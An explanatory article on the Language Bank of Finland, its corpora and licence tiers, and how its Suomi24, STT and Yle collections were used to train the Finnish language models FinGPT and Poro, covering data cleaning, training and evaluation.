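# The Language Bank of Finland and the use of its corpora to train Finnish language models

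## What the Language Bank is, who runs it and what it holds

The Language Bank of Finland (Kielipankki) is an online service that stores collections of text, speech and sign language and lets researchers search, process and download them. Most of its users study language, but historians, social scientists and computer scientists use it too. It is free for researchers and students. Companies can get some datasets for a fee, according to *The Language Bank of Finland*, a service page from CSC, the computing centre that runs the servers. The service dates from the 1990s and developed around academic research. In recent years, developers of Finnish language models have also used it, because a model needs a great deal of text and Finnish, with fewer than six million speakers, has comparatively little.

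The Language Bank stores corpora, which are collections of text or recorded speech prepared so that a computer can search or process them. Their size is given in words or tokens. In a corpus search tool, a token is a word or a punctuation mark, while in a language model it is the unit in which the model processes text, often only part of a word. For example, *taloomme* ("into our house") is one token in the search tool but may be two or three in a model. Figures for the archive and for a training set are therefore hard to compare directly. A model's token count for the same Finnish text will usually be clearly higher because Finnish words have long endings.

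Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text from the ones before it, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. *FinGPT* (2023) describes a family of Finnish models pretrained from scratch in seven sizes, from 186 million to 13.3 billion parameters. A model has open weights when its developers publish the trained parameters as files that others can run and adapt. People can download the weights without handling the training text or accepting the terms on which an archive released it.

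### Who runs it

The University of Helsinki and CSC – IT Center for Science run the Language Bank together. Helsinki obtains new corpora, develops tools and organises courses, while CSC provides the technical services, according to the Language Bank of Finland's *FIN-CLARIAH*. Users report broken downloads to CSC and send questions about corpora to Helsinki. The Finnish state and the country's higher education institutions own CSC, which also hosts the LUMI supercomputer. CSC's *The Language Bank detailed service description*, last updated in May 2025, describes the company as provider of the service "for the FIN-CLARIN consortium".

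FIN-CLARIN, the body behind the Language Bank, consists of eight universities, CSC and the Institute for the Languages of Finland, and is represented by the University of Helsinki. Its members agreed in 2007 to deposit their language resources in the Language Bank as a common repository. FIN-CLARIN is also Finland's part of CLARIN, a European research infrastructure for language data, which Finland joined as a member state in November 2015. CLARIN's national centres use compatible catalogue records and logins, and since 2025 users have been able to search text corpora in several countries with one query. The Language Bank of Finland (2025) announced in its December newsletter that the Finnish material in this search covers the National Library's newspapers and the latest version of the Suomi24 discussion forum.

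The University of Helsinki and CSC started the Language Bank around 1996–1997. FIN-CLARIN followed in 2006, at first as an advisory board. Its funding is modest, judging by the Language Bank of Finland's *FIN-CLARIAH Roadmap*, an application from about 2020 for recognition as a national research infrastructure. Until 2012 the University of Helsinki gave FIN-CLARIN roughly a million euros a year. The Academy of Finland, since renamed the Research Council of Finland, then began to fund it, and by the late 2010s covered about 70 percent of a budget of similar size. The plan for 2022–2030 came to 9.2 million euros, with 6.6 million for Helsinki and 2.7 million for CSC. Members also estimate that they contribute about three million euros' worth of work a year on datasets and tools that they then deposit. So the grants mostly pay for coordination and upkeep, and most of the work of making corpora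 happens elsewhere.

That application proposed joining FIN-CLARIN with DARIAH-FI, a newer Finnish network for digital research in the humanities and social sciences. The joint infrastructure, FIN-CLARIAH, held its kick-off in June 2022 and brought in the National Library and the National Archives. Its current Research Council grant began on 1 January 2026 and runs for 24 months, according to its project reports.

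Krister Lindén directs the Language Bank and coordinates FIN-CLARIN nationally. He came to the work with experience running Lingsoft, a language technology company. In the Language Bank of Finland's *Abstracts and posters at FIN-CLARIAH Meeting* (2026), written for the thirtieth anniversary that November, he makes a strategic case for the archive, calling curated and legally cleared national corpora the "vital baseline required to train, fine-tune, and benchmark localized AI models". He names FinGPT among the open models that can use such material.

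CSC still describes the Language Bank as a service for researchers, but project plans now also include model training. FIN-CLARIAH's work plan for 2026–2029 set May 2026 as the date for upgrading storage to handle data "needed to both train and use foundational models", meaning large general-purpose models. Under the same plan, the National Library is to build by December 2028 a research environment for publications still in copyright, and to test it with researchers in 2029.

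### What it holds

According to the roadmap application, the Language Bank had about five million documents in more than 200 datasets around 2020. They contained 13 billion words of Finnish, 3.5 billion of Swedish and 3.5 billion of other languages. The Language Bank has since added a good deal of material and lost at least one important source, so the total of 20 billion words is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The number of corpora depends on how they are counted. Korp, the search interface, divides the National Library's newspapers by year of publication, which helps to explain why the sample screen in the Language Bank of Finland's *Korp user guide* has 923 corpora.

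*The Newspaper and Periodical Corpus of the National Library of Finland*, from the Language Bank of Finland, covers newspapers and periodicals from 1771 to 2021. The Language Bank also holds wire stories of the Finnish News Agency (STT) from 1992 onward and online news from the public broadcaster Yle, in Finnish from 2011 onward and in Swedish from 2012 onward. Smaller collections cover magazines, trade union journals and a year of reader comments on the website of the daily *Helsingin Sanomat*.

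The old newspapers were scanned from paper, and the software that converted the page images to text did so with very uneven accuracy. The Language Bank of Finland warns that some parts are "of terrible quality". Historians who search the text will miss some hits, and a model trained on it will learn from the garbled strings too unless its developers filter them out. Only a small part of such large collections can be corrected by hand. In the magazine corpus of the Institute for the Languages of Finland, the character recognition has been checked for 670,000 tokens, while the weekly *Suomen Kuvalehti* alone accounts for about 5.4 million.

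Suomi24 is a popular Finnish discussion forum. Its corpus now covers 2001 to 2023 and contains the informal written Finnish that newspapers lack. For example, the word *jästi*, which the Finnish translator of the Harry Potter books chose for "muggle", appears in the forum's sections on pets and relationships. Mietta Lennes, a project planner at the Language Bank, gave this example in *The Language Bank records language and culture*, a University of Helsinki article for the bank's twentieth anniversary in 2016.

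The Language Bank holds transcripts of parliament's plenary sessions, aligned with the sound and linked to the video, and a separate set that Aalto University cut into short samples for training speech recognition. The training portion of that set has 3,130 hours of Finnish speech, according to the Language Bank's *Aalto Finnish Parliament ASR Corpus 2008-2020 (fi-parliament-asr)*. Its transcripts contain 19.4 million words, about 0.15 percent of the 13 billion words of Finnish text in the 2020 count, so even a speech corpus this large can add almost nothing to the pretraining of a text model.

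The historical and literary holdings include texts in Old Literary Finnish, the letters of the novelist Aleksis Kivi, Kalle Päätalo's autobiographical *Iijoki* novels, and cuneiform texts from ancient Mesopotamia, which a Helsinki centre of excellence studies. Much of this material is very valuable to specialists but of little use to anyone who needs large amounts of modern Finnish.

Swedish, Finland's other national language, has its own mode in Korp. In 2025 the Language Bank released a corpus of Finland-Swedish speech donated by volunteers and added new parts to its corpora of Finnish Sign Language and Finland-Swedish Sign Language. Sámi, a group of languages spoken in Finland, Norway, Sweden and Russia, has been harder to cover. Matthiesen (2024), in *Data collection for minority languages*, reported a general understanding that the Language Bank could be the main distributor of Sámi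 recordings from the Nordic broadcasters. Test transfers had already taken place and the partners broadly agreed on the technical side, but the broadcasters were still working out whether the law allowed them to share the recordings.

### From deposit to user

The Language Bank accepts material from researchers in Finland and from researchers of Finnish and related languages anywhere. Depositors must make sure that they have the right to distribute the data for research, and must prepare it so that others can understand it. The staff then process the material. In 2024, for example, the Language Bank published a new version of the oldest part of the National Library's newspapers. To make it, the staff extracted the text from the library's files, split it into tokens and added a grammatical analysis. They then converted the result to VRT, a format that puts each token on its own line with its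 grammatical labels beside it, and compiled a list of the publications included. Matthiesen also mentions a set of notes for users on inconsistencies found after publication.

Each version of a corpus has a metadata record (a catalogue entry describing its contents and terms of use) and a persistent identifier. The identifier begins with *urn:nbn:fi:lb-* and leads to the record even if the web address changes, so scholars can cite the exact version they used. CLARIN's common catalogue includes the same records, so people in other countries can find Finnish corpora there. Each entry in the Language Bank's own list also has a licence label, which puts the corpus in one of three access tiers (public, academic or restricted), and links to the places where users can open it.

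The list gives a support level too, and the Language Bank of Finland's *Corpora deposited in the Language Bank* defines the three grades:

- **A:** the corpus is under active development, and staff fix problems as soon as possible.
- **B:** staff develop it only when users ask, and may need outside help to fix it.
- **C:** the corpus comes "as is", with no fixes and no development.

The grade indicates how much maintenance users can expect. A level C corpus may be excellent, but anyone who trains a model on it will have to find and fix the errors themselves.

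A corpus can be available in up to three places. Korp lets users search corpora in a web browser, and the download service provides the files. CSC also keeps copies of some corpora on its computing servers, so researchers working there don't have to transfer very large files. A few datasets exist only on those servers. Only the computing servers require a CSC account. Until 2026 the copies were on a supercomputer called Puhti, which CSC replaced that summer with Roihu. Under the plan in the Language Bank of Finland's *Kielipankki tools and data to be moved from Puhti to Roihu* (2026), the copies on Roihu are zipped archives.

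### Searching a corpus and downloading it

Korp, a search tool that the University of Gothenburg develops, finds every sentence that contains a given word or grammatical pattern. It shows one sentence per line, with the match in the middle. Because most corpora have grammatical labels, a search for the base form *talo*, "house", also finds *taloon* and *taloihin*. Korp counts the hits per million tokens and can plot them over time.

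It can also rank the words that typically accompany a given word, such as the subjects of a verb, by a measure called lexicographer's mutual information:

LMI(A, B) = n_AB × log₂( (n × n_AB) / (n_A × n_B) )

Here n is the number of all subject–verb pairs in the selected corpora, n_A the number with A as subject, n_B the number with B as verb, and n_AB the number with both. In an invented example of a million pairs, "dog" is the subject 2,000 times, "bark" is the verb 500 times, and the two occur together 300 times. The score is 300 × log₂ 300, or about 2,470. If the pronoun "she" is the subject 100,000 times and occurs with "bark" 50 times, the fraction equals one and the score is zero, because chance alone would produce 50 such pairs. "Dog" therefore rises to the top of the list and "she" drops out, even though "she" is much more common.

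This is often all a linguist needs, without downloading the full text. But pretraining a language model requires whole texts in their original order, because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, across sentences and paragraphs. Korp shows at most 1,000 hits per page. At fifteen words per sentence, 13 billion words would fill nearly 870,000 such pages, and the sentences would be separated from their articles. A developer therefore needs the corpus files, from either the download service or CSC's servers, and then has to convert their one-token-per-line format back into running text.

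The text's owners also treat the two kinds of access differently. The licence for the full-text versions of the STT archive ended on 21 February 2025, and users had to stop using their copies and delete them from their devices, according to the Language Bank of Finland's *STT:n uutisarkisto (1992-)*. The Korp versions, which show only a limited context around each hit, stayed available, as did versions with the sentences in scrambled order. A scrambled corpus still works for counting words or studying sentence structure, but it is a poor substitute as training text because a model can learn grammar and vocabulary from it but little about how one sentence follows from another. The Language Bank's notice does not mention any models already trained on the full text.

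## How a corpus is licensed and who may use it

Before the Language Bank can distribute a corpus, whoever holds rights in it signs a deposition agreement. The template, the Language Bank of Finland's *Agreement on the Distribution of Language Resources in the CLARIN Service*, provides for up to three parties. The University of Helsinki signs as the Language Bank. The rightholder is the person or organisation that owns the copyright or related rights in the text or recording. The data controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, signs only if the corpus contains such data. A publisher or university can be both rightholder and controller, in which case two signatures are enough.

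One annex to the template contains general terms that stay the same for every corpus, as Lennes explained in a talk about the template. Others describe the corpus, set out the licence and list any parts that belong to someone else. A newspaper's archive may include articles by freelancers, for example, and the newspaper can license only the rights it has. According to FIN-CLARIAH, the Language Bank added an annex on personal data in 2022, when it rewrote the template so that the bank could accept corpora containing such data.

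Depositors choose how much control to keep. They can hand the corpus over under a permanent, irrevocable licence and let the University of Helsinki decide who gets it. The university may ask the depositor's opinion of an application to use restricted material, but it can go ahead if it can't reach the depositor within five working days. If depositors keep the decision for themselves, the licence lasts only as long as the agreement, and the Language Bank forwards each application to them and waits for an answer. They can also release the corpus under a public licence such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), which lets anyone reuse it with credit and which they can't revoke. For someone who wants to train a model, this choice determines whom to ask and how secure the permission is.

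The depositor also ticks the conditions that users must follow, which become short labels on the end-user licence, and can write any special conditions in a blank field. The version history in the Language Bank of Finland's *CLARIN End-User License Agreements (EULA)* shows that the standard wording has changed over time, so two corpora with the same label may have slightly different terms.

### The three access tiers

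Anyone can open a PUB (public) corpus without signing in. The standard PUB licence lets users copy, modify and redistribute the material, but a PUB corpus can still have restrictions. For example, according to *Rights and Licenses*, a CSC training page for users, people may redistribute video of parliament's sessions, but not in a way that implies parliament endorses the context.

To use an ACA (academic) corpus, users sign in with an account from a recognised research institution. They don't have to apply or explain what they want the corpus for. The licence covers "educational, teaching or research purposes in the End-User's organization". Every ACA licence also includes the labels ID (users must identify themselves), BY (they must credit the authors) and NORED (they may not pass the corpus on).

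Access to a RES (restricted) corpus requires a personal application through the Language Bank Rights service. Applicants accept the licence and submit a research plan, and some also need their supervisor's approval. The process typically takes up to a week, according to the Language Bank of Finland. The right is personal and covers only the agreed purpose. For a few months in 2022, the standard RES licence covered the applicant's whole research group. The current licence does not, so each member of a team that trains a model presumably needs their own permission.

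### The conditions that matter for training

None of the standard labels mentions training AI models. The Language Bank of Finland last updated its terms of use on 12 June 2026, well after developers had begun training Finnish models on its corpora, but developers still have to work out from general wording whether training is allowed.

NC forbids use "for profit-making purposes". Under the terms, research projects involving Business Finland (the state agency that funds innovation), the Academy of Finland or similar funders do not count as profit-making, even if companies pay part of the cost. A university that trains a model in a publicly funded project is therefore fairly safe under NC. But the exemption applies to the project, so it does not cover a company that later downloads the finished model and sells a service built on it. Whether NC binds that company depends on whether the licence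 of the training text also covers the model, which is a question of copyright law.

The LRT label limits a corpus to "language research and technology development". It describes what model developers do more closely than any other label, but it is a restriction, so its absence does not bar them from using a corpus. The label is rare, or at least likely to become so, because the current deposition template has no box for it.

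The PLAN condition limits users to the purpose stated in their research plan. Someone who got a corpus to study news headlines can't then use it to pretrain a model. A developer whose plan describes one model would be wise to apply again before training another.

The NORED label bars users from giving the corpus to third parties, except subcontractors under suitable agreements. A university can therefore pay an outside firm to process the text, but it can't publish the training text alongside the model, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the model learned from or to repeat the training. Another label, DEP, partly addresses this. Developers who clean a corpus or remove duplicates can make a separate agreement to distribute the improved version through the Language Bank, where other researchers can get it.

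ND, which restricts derivative works, is worded in two ways. The terms of use define such works as those "containing copyrighted parts of the original", while the deposition template also covers new works "derived from the Resource". The difference could matter a good deal to a developer who wants to publish model weights, because it is hard to show that weights contain parts of a newspaper article but much easier to argue that they derive from it. The Finnish Text Collection, a set of newspapers, journals and books from the 1990s, has an edition for commercial use. Its licence, the Language Bank of Finland's *CLARIN RES end-user license +ID +PLAN +BY +NORED +ND v2.2*, omits NC but includes ND, so a company may profit from its work with the texts but may not distribute derivative works.

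The basic grant in all three tiers lets users copy and modify a corpus and make it part of a "derived work", by any known or future means. This wording can reasonably be read to cover training a model for research inside a university. Publishing the model for everyone is harder to justify under an ACA licence, because the same sentence limits use to research and teaching in the user's own organisation. Depositors could settle the matter by addressing AI training in the blank field for special conditions.

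### Three corpora compared

The Suomi24 forum, the Yle news archives and the STT news agency archive are large collections of modern Finnish, and each comes in several versions with different terms. The full text of Suomi24 is under the Language Bank of Finland's *CLARIN ACA end-user license +NC v2.1*, and the media company City Digital Group holds the rights. Yle's licence, which the Language Bank updated in November 2025, covers 16 versions of its Finnish and Swedish news. STT's full texts had the strictest licence of the three, the Language Bank's *CLARIN RES end-user license +ID +PLAN +BY +NC +NORED +DEP +OTHER v2.2*.

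| Corpus and version | Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Suomi24, full text | ACA | ID, BY, NC, NORED |
| Suomi24, sentences in Korp, 2021–2023 | PUB | CC BY-NC |
| Yle, original order (Finnish 2011–2024, Swedish 2012–2020) | ACA | ID, BY, NC, NORED |
| Yle, scrambled sentences, Finnish 2011–2021 | PUB | CC BY |
| Yle, scrambled sentences, Finnish 2022–2024 | PUB | Open to everyone |
| STT, full text from 1992 | RES, ended 21 February 2025 | ID, PLAN, BY, NC, NORED, DEP, OTHER |
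| STT, scrambled sentences in Korp, 1992–2018 | PUB | CC BY-NC |

Some catalogue records are inconsistent. The national research portal Research.fi has two entries for the same Suomi24 sentences. *Suomi24 virkkeet -korpus 2021-2023, Korp-versio* (2024) lists them as open, under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licence, while *The Suomi24 Sentences Corpus 2021-2023, Korp version* (2024) lists restricted access and version 2.0. Both versions of the licence forbid commercial use, so the discrepancy matters little here, but anyone building a training set should check the licence itself.

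Yle is the clearest example of a rightholder offering different versions of its material to different users. In March 2026 the Language Bank released Yle's news from 2022–2024 in two versions with identical sentences, as announced in its *Yle Finnish News Archive 2022-2024 available for download in VRT format* (2026). Academic users get the sentences in their original order, and everyone else gets them scrambled within each article. The Language Bank of Finland's *Yle Finnish News Archive 2019-2021, scrambled, VRT* has a CC BY licence, which allows commercial use, so a company can train a product on those sentences if it credits the source. Companies can't make commercial use of the versions that keep whole articles in order, which suit pretraining best.

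The standard licence text grants a "perpetual" right for as long as the copyright lasts, but STT's non-standard conditions, labelled OTHER, let it end the licence with three months' notice, and it did. The archive for 1992–2018 alone had about 2.8 million items, according to Research.fi's *Finnish News Agency Archive 1992-2018, CoNLL-U, source*. Users could keep limited extracts already used in public presentations of their research, but the licence has no similar exception for trained models. The Yle and Suomi24 licences don't give the rightholder this power to end the licence. The Language Bank can amend them on "legitimate grounds", such as a change in the law, with sixty days' notice.

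### What PRIV adds

The PRIV label means that a corpus contains personal data, such as a speaker's voice, age and home town. None of the licences in the table has this label, which is a little surprising for Suomi24, a forum where people write about their own lives. Even without the label, researchers who find personal data in the forum must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

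When a user receives a PRIV corpus, the user or their university or employer becomes a data controller, with legal duties towards the people in the corpus. Under the Language Bank of Finland's *CLARIN RES end-user license +ID +PLAN +BY +PRIV +NORED +OTHER v2.2*, a model licence for such material, users must first make sure that their home organisation allows them to accept the terms. They also publish a privacy notice and send the link to the Language Bank. The notice explains, among other things, why they process the data, who processes it and how long they will keep it. The Language Bank usually can't write to the people in a corpus because it doesn't know who they are, so it puts the links on its website for them to find.

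Users must delete the personal data when they no longer have a legal purpose for processing them. In the deposition template, the controller can limit a corpus to one approved research plan, to non-commercial research, or to some other purpose, but the choice must match what the people in the corpus were originally told about the use of their data. If a research group told its interviewees that it would use the recordings to study a dialect, it can't simply tick a box that lets others train a commercial speech model on them.

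Some controllers also forbid processing outside Finland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). In general, users in the area and in countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate can get a PRIV corpus on the same terms as users in Finland. For other countries, the controller must assess the risks case by case. The applicant must explain why the transfer is necessary and whether there is an alternative in Europe, according to the Language Bank of Finland's *Henkilötietojen siirtäminen EU:n ja Euroopan talousalueen ulkopuolelle* ("Transferring personal data outside the EU and the European Economic Area"). A developer who rents computing power abroad would have to settle whether the transfer is allowed before moving any files. The University of Helsinki doesn't count it as a transfer when one of its researchers opens their own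 data at a conference overseas.

### Donated speech and the commercial licence

The Language Bank can also license speech recordings to companies. According to the Language Bank, volunteers recorded themselves for two campaigns, Donate Speech (Lahjoita puhetta) in Finnish and Donera Prat in Finland-Swedish, both of which have ended. Donate Speech is available as a complete set, an annotated set, a selection and a sample, and Donera Prat as a complete set and a sample. The Language Bank distributes the recordings for language research and for developing applications that understand or produce speech.

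Companies sign a separate contract that includes the Language Bank of Finland's *General Terms of Speech Material Use (commercial use)*. They pay a fee set in their individual contract and receive a copy of the recordings. The contract lasts ten years, and a company can end it earlier with thirty days' notice but gets no refund. The company may not share the recordings, even with another company in the same group, but subcontractors can process them on its behalf. The same terms apply to Donera Prat.

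Under the licence, companies may use the recordings only to research and develop speech applications. Speech recognition and synthetic voices clearly qualify. A text-only language model trained on the transcripts probably doesn't, because it doesn't process or produce speech.

Several terms protect the donors. Companies may not try to identify speakers, combine the recordings with personal data from elsewhere, or compare them with other recordings to see if the voice is the same. They must publish a privacy statement before they start. If they find names and contact details, or accidentally recorded speech, they must tell the Language Bank. The Language Bank can then issue a new version of the corpus, for example to protect a donor's legal rights, and each company must delete the old version without delay and replace it. The terms don't require companies to retrain models trained on the old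 version.

When the contract ends, a speech company must delete the recordings, but it owns and can keep using any "software and models" from which nobody can restore the recordings, the personal data in them or the speakers' voices. Its position is therefore much clearer than that of a researcher who trained a model on STT's articles.

The test is vague. The terms don't specify who checks a model, by what method, or how hard they should try to restore the material. An engineer might fail to extract a recording today and succeed in five years with a better technique, and it is unclear whether the company would then lose its right to the model. The word "restored" is also ambiguous for voices, since a speech synthesiser may not reproduce any actual recording and still speak in a voice that a donor's family would recognise. A speech recogniser can pass the test more easily because it outputs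 text, but it could still reveal personal data if it had memorised a donor's name or address. The terms also don't specify what a company must do with a model that fails.

Companies and universities have worked together on such systems in LAREINA, a project that Business Finland funded for 2023–2026. The University of Helsinki coordinates it and works on speech synthesis, while Aalto University works on speech recognition, according to the Language Bank of Finland's *Accessing Data for Large Language-based Text and Speech Models* (2025). The project covers Finnish, Finland-Swedish and the Sámi languages. Five companies, including Tietoevry and Lingsoft, are partners, along with the National Audiovisual Institute and the social insurance agency Kela. They planned to test the components in call centres and machine translation, among other uses, and to publish the results under a licence that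 allows commercial use, partly through the Language Bank.

LAREINA, which has Business Finland funding and companies as partners, is also the kind of project that the exception in NC describes. If such a project trained a speech recogniser on an NC corpus, the exception would cover the research. It would be much less clear whether a partner could then sell the recogniser, even though commercial use was one of the project's aims from the start.

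## How the corpora became training data for FinGPT and Poro

TurkuNLP, a language technology group at the University of Turku, built FinGPT with the National Library of Finland, the chipmaker AMD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The team prepared the text and trained the models between autumn 2022 and early 2023, when no Finnish generative model yet had more than a billion parameters. FinGPT's lead author, Risto Luukkonen, later described the project in a master's thesis, *Pretraining Large Language Models for Finnish* (2025).

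The main obstacle was a shortage of Finnish text. The team wanted to follow the training recipe of OpenAI's GPT-3, which called for 300 billion tokens. But Finnish makes up less than one percent of Wikipedia and of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It also has no large, closely related language whose text could fill the gap. Sampo Pyysalo of TurkuNLP told Kielipankki in an interview that Finnish collections of the necessary size "are not readily available". The team therefore combined web crawls with corpora from the Language Bank.

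### Where the text came from

*FinGPT* reports that the team had 207 billion characters from eleven Finnish sources after cleaning. The table groups the sources by supplier. The last column reflects the team's decision to repeat some sources in the training set.

| Supplier | Sources | Characters (billions) | Share | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Parsebank, mC4, CC-Fi | 160.9 | 77.7% | 77.1% |
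| Language Bank | Suomi24, STT, Yle | 24.4 | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| National Library | E-books, archived web pages | 19.3 | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Others | Wikipedia, Projekti Lönnrot, Reddit | 2.3 | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Forum discussions from Suomi24 provided 20.6 billion of the Language Bank's 24.4 billion characters, or about 84 percent. Edited news from STT and Yle provided 2.2 billion and 1.6 billion characters, together less than two percent of the whole training set. The persistent identifiers in the list of sources show that the team used Suomi24 discussions from 2001 to 2020, STT news from 1992 to 2018, and four Yle collections from 2011 to 2020, two of them in easy-to-read Finnish.

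The team gave the news a weight of two, so each article appeared twice in every pass through the data. Wikipedia and the out-of-copyright books of Projekti Lönnrot, a volunteer digitisation project, appeared three times. Luukkonen explains that the team wanted to emphasise sources known to be of high quality. The weighting raised the news to only 3.3 percent of the total. Suomi24 had a weight of one, like most of the web text.

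It is unclear how much these corpora improved the models, because the team didn't train a comparison model without them. The web crawls also contained both standard and informal Finnish. Using an automatic genre classifier, the team labelled 7 to 15 percent of the pages in each crawl as discussion. Yle's news and the Suomi24 forum are on the open web, so the crawls probably included some of the same pages as the corpora.

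The National Library gave the team about 30,000 e-books still in copyright, totalling 13.5 billion characters, more than three times as much as all the news from the Language Bank. It also provided web pages from its archive, including daily, weekly and monthly copies of newspaper sites. Processing reduced the web pages from 85 billion characters to 5.8 billion, presumably because the library had saved many of the same articles repeatedly. The team counted the library's texts among the best in the dataset but could not share them, so nobody can fully repeat the training without the library's help.

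Pyysalo hoped to make the complete training texts available to researchers through the Language Bank, which was already a source of training data. This would have required the agreement of everyone who held rights in the texts.

### How the team cleaned the text

The text went through five steps, and the edited sources skipped two of them.

| Step | Amount removed or changed | Exempt sources |
|---|---|---|
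| Removing duplicates | No overall figure | None |
| Rule-based filter | Under 5% of texts in most sources | None named |
| Perplexity filter | 15–20% of web crawls, 2–5% of social media | News, Lönnrot, Wikipedia |
| Toxicity filter | 23% of CC-Fi, 1–5% of other filtered sources | News, Lönnrot, Wikipedia |
| Masking personal data | About 0.2% of characters | None named |

The team found duplicates with a program called Onion, which compares short sequences of words. Onion marked a line as a duplicate if at least half of the line's sequences had appeared earlier. The team then cut duplicate lines from the start and end of each document, and threw out the document if at least half of the remaining lines were duplicates.

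This step probably removed a good deal of Suomi24. The downloaded forum archive had five billion words, and 20.6 billion characters remained, or about four per original word, compared with about seven for Yle and STT. Forum users write shorter words than journalists, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the later filters each removed only a few percent.

The team ran Onion on each source separately, so it could not detect duplicates across sources. Two of the web crawls, mC4 and CC-Fi, come from Common Crawl, and 65 percent of the addresses in mC4 also occur in CC-Fi. A news agency story that a newspaper had republished online could also have stayed in both the STT archive and the library's web pages. The 207 billion characters therefore include an unknown amount of duplicate text.

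The rule-based filter removed documents that were unlikely to be Finnish prose because they had too many digits, punctuation marks or foreign letters, had very short lines, or kept repeating the same few words.

The perplexity filter used a small language model trained on good Finnish. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model assigns the N words of a line the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then:

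perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

The team deleted lines with a perplexity above 100,000, meaning that the model predicts their words less well than if it picked each one at random from 100,000 equally likely words. This limit is very lenient and should remove mainly garbled text while keeping most slang and dialect. Even so, it removed up to a fifth of the web crawls.

The toxicity filter was a classifier that detected obscenities, threats and attacks on people's identity. TurkuNLP had trained it on English comments machine-translated into Finnish. The filter removed much more from CC-Fi than from any other source, probably because CC-Fi was the only web source not already filtered for obscenity.

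Finally, scripts masked personal data such as email addresses and possible phone numbers, which simple rules can find because they follow a fixed pattern. Such rules are much less useful for a forum post that describes a neighbour's illness or divorce, so the training text very likely still contained personal information.

### Training on LUMI

The team trained FinGPT on LUMI, then the third most powerful supercomputer in the world, in what CSC calls a pilot project. The team used up to 192 nodes, each with four AMD graphics processors (GPUs), and briefly had access to LUMI's full capacity. Most software for training large models was written for Nvidia processors, so the team had to adapt it to AMD's, and later used the same software for Poro. After the pilot, the group received another two million GPU hours from Finland's share of LUMI, according to CSC. High Performance Language Technologies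 (HPLT), a European project to which the group belongs, received three million.

The team split the text into tokens using a vocabulary of 131,072 entries, which is large for a single language, because Finnish words take so many forms. The weighted dataset came to 38 billion tokens. To match GPT-3, the team trained each of the seven models on 300 billion tokens, or about eight passes through the dataset. Because STT and Yle articles had extra weight, each model processed them about sixteen times.

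The repetition seems to have limited the largest model. On FIN-bench, a Finnish test set the team made for the project, the 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 8-billion one. The team suspected that the larger model had too many parameters for the amount of unique text and had begun to overfit, meaning it learned the training text too closely to do well on anything else. They estimated that about ten billion parameters might be the practical limit for a model trained on Finnish alone.

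FIN-bench has 3,919 questions on subjects such as arithmetic, analogies, emotions and general knowledge. The team machine-translated most of the tasks from BIG-bench, an English collection, and corrected them by hand. They dropped about 40 percent of the questions on popular misconceptions because these were too American. The best earlier Finnish model scored 38.5 percent, and the best FinGPT model beat it by more than ten percentage points.

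The team also tried adding Finnish to an existing model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and had been trained on 46 languages, but not Finnish. They trained it on another 44 billion tokens, of which a fifth were Finnish and the rest came from BLOOM's original data, and called the result BLUUMI. It scored 12 to 18 points higher than BLOOM on FIN-bench and did about as well as BLOOM in English. It also beat all the FinGPT models, although it was trained on fewer than nine billion tokens of Finnish. For a small language, starting from a large multilingual model can therefore be a better use of scarce text than training from scratch, although a model of BLUUMI's size is expensive to run.

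The team tested the models for toxicity by having them generate text without a prompt. About two percent of FinGPT's texts were classified as toxic, compared with more than five percent for an earlier family of Finnish models whose developer had not filtered the training text. This suggests that the filter worked, but the team used the same classifier to filter the training text and to assess the output. The classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of abuse both times, so the true rate could be higher. The team checked only a small sample by hand.

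FinGPT's developers tested the 13-billion-parameter model for gender bias by asking it to complete sentences such as "The name of the electrician was". The names broadly matched Finnish employment statistics, but the model exaggerated some patterns and reversed others. It gave practical nurses a woman's name every time, although 11 percent of them are men. It gave senior physicians a man's name 91 percent of the time, although women hold 60 percent of these posts. It gave office cleaners a man's name about two thirds of the time, although 83 percent of them are women.

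None of the models was trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and the team advised against using them in products for the public without further work. Luukkonen now calls the models and datasets somewhat outdated.

### What Poro kept and what it dropped

Poro 34B ("poro" means reindeer) has 34 billion parameters. TurkuNLP made it with HPLT and the Finnish company Silo AI, now part of AMD, and training began on LUMI in September 2023. The developers avoided FinGPT's shortage of text by adding other languages. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run of one trillion tokens, of which slightly more than half were English, almost a third were computer code, 13 percent were Finnish, and just under one percent were pairs of English and Finnish sentences.

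The Finnish part of Poro's training data was FinGPT's dataset without the National Library's e-books and archived web pages, which the developers left out because copyright prevented them from sharing the texts. Poro was trained on the remaining 32 billion tokens four times. Earlier research had found that repeated text quickly loses its value after about four passes.

Poro was trained on all the Language Bank corpora used for FinGPT. Silo AI's *Poro 34B Model Card* lists Suomi24, STT and the four Yle collections with the same identifiers as FinGPT. News made up about 2 percent of the Finnish text, and forum posts, nearly all from Suomi24, made up about 13 percent. The Language Bank corpora therefore made up close to 15 percent of the Finnish text, a little higher than in FinGPT, but only about 2 percent of everything the model processed.

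The Language Bank's texts were also in copyright, and their licences didn't allow the developers to pass them on. The difference is probably that other researchers could get these texts from the archive, whereas the library had given its texts to a single project. Luukkonen notes that the STT texts are no longer available this way because their licence has ended. An outsider could not assemble the same data today to repeat Poro's training. The weights remain available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use even though the corpora came with non-commercial terms.

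Poro scored 66.3 percent on FIN-bench, compared with 49.7 percent for the best FinGPT model. It overtook FinGPT after a tenth of its training, when it had processed only about 13 billion tokens of Finnish. Training on English and code evidently helped Poro with Finnish tasks, but it was also more than four times as large as that FinGPT model, so the two effects are hard to separate. The developers did not have the resources to test their choices of data one at a time.

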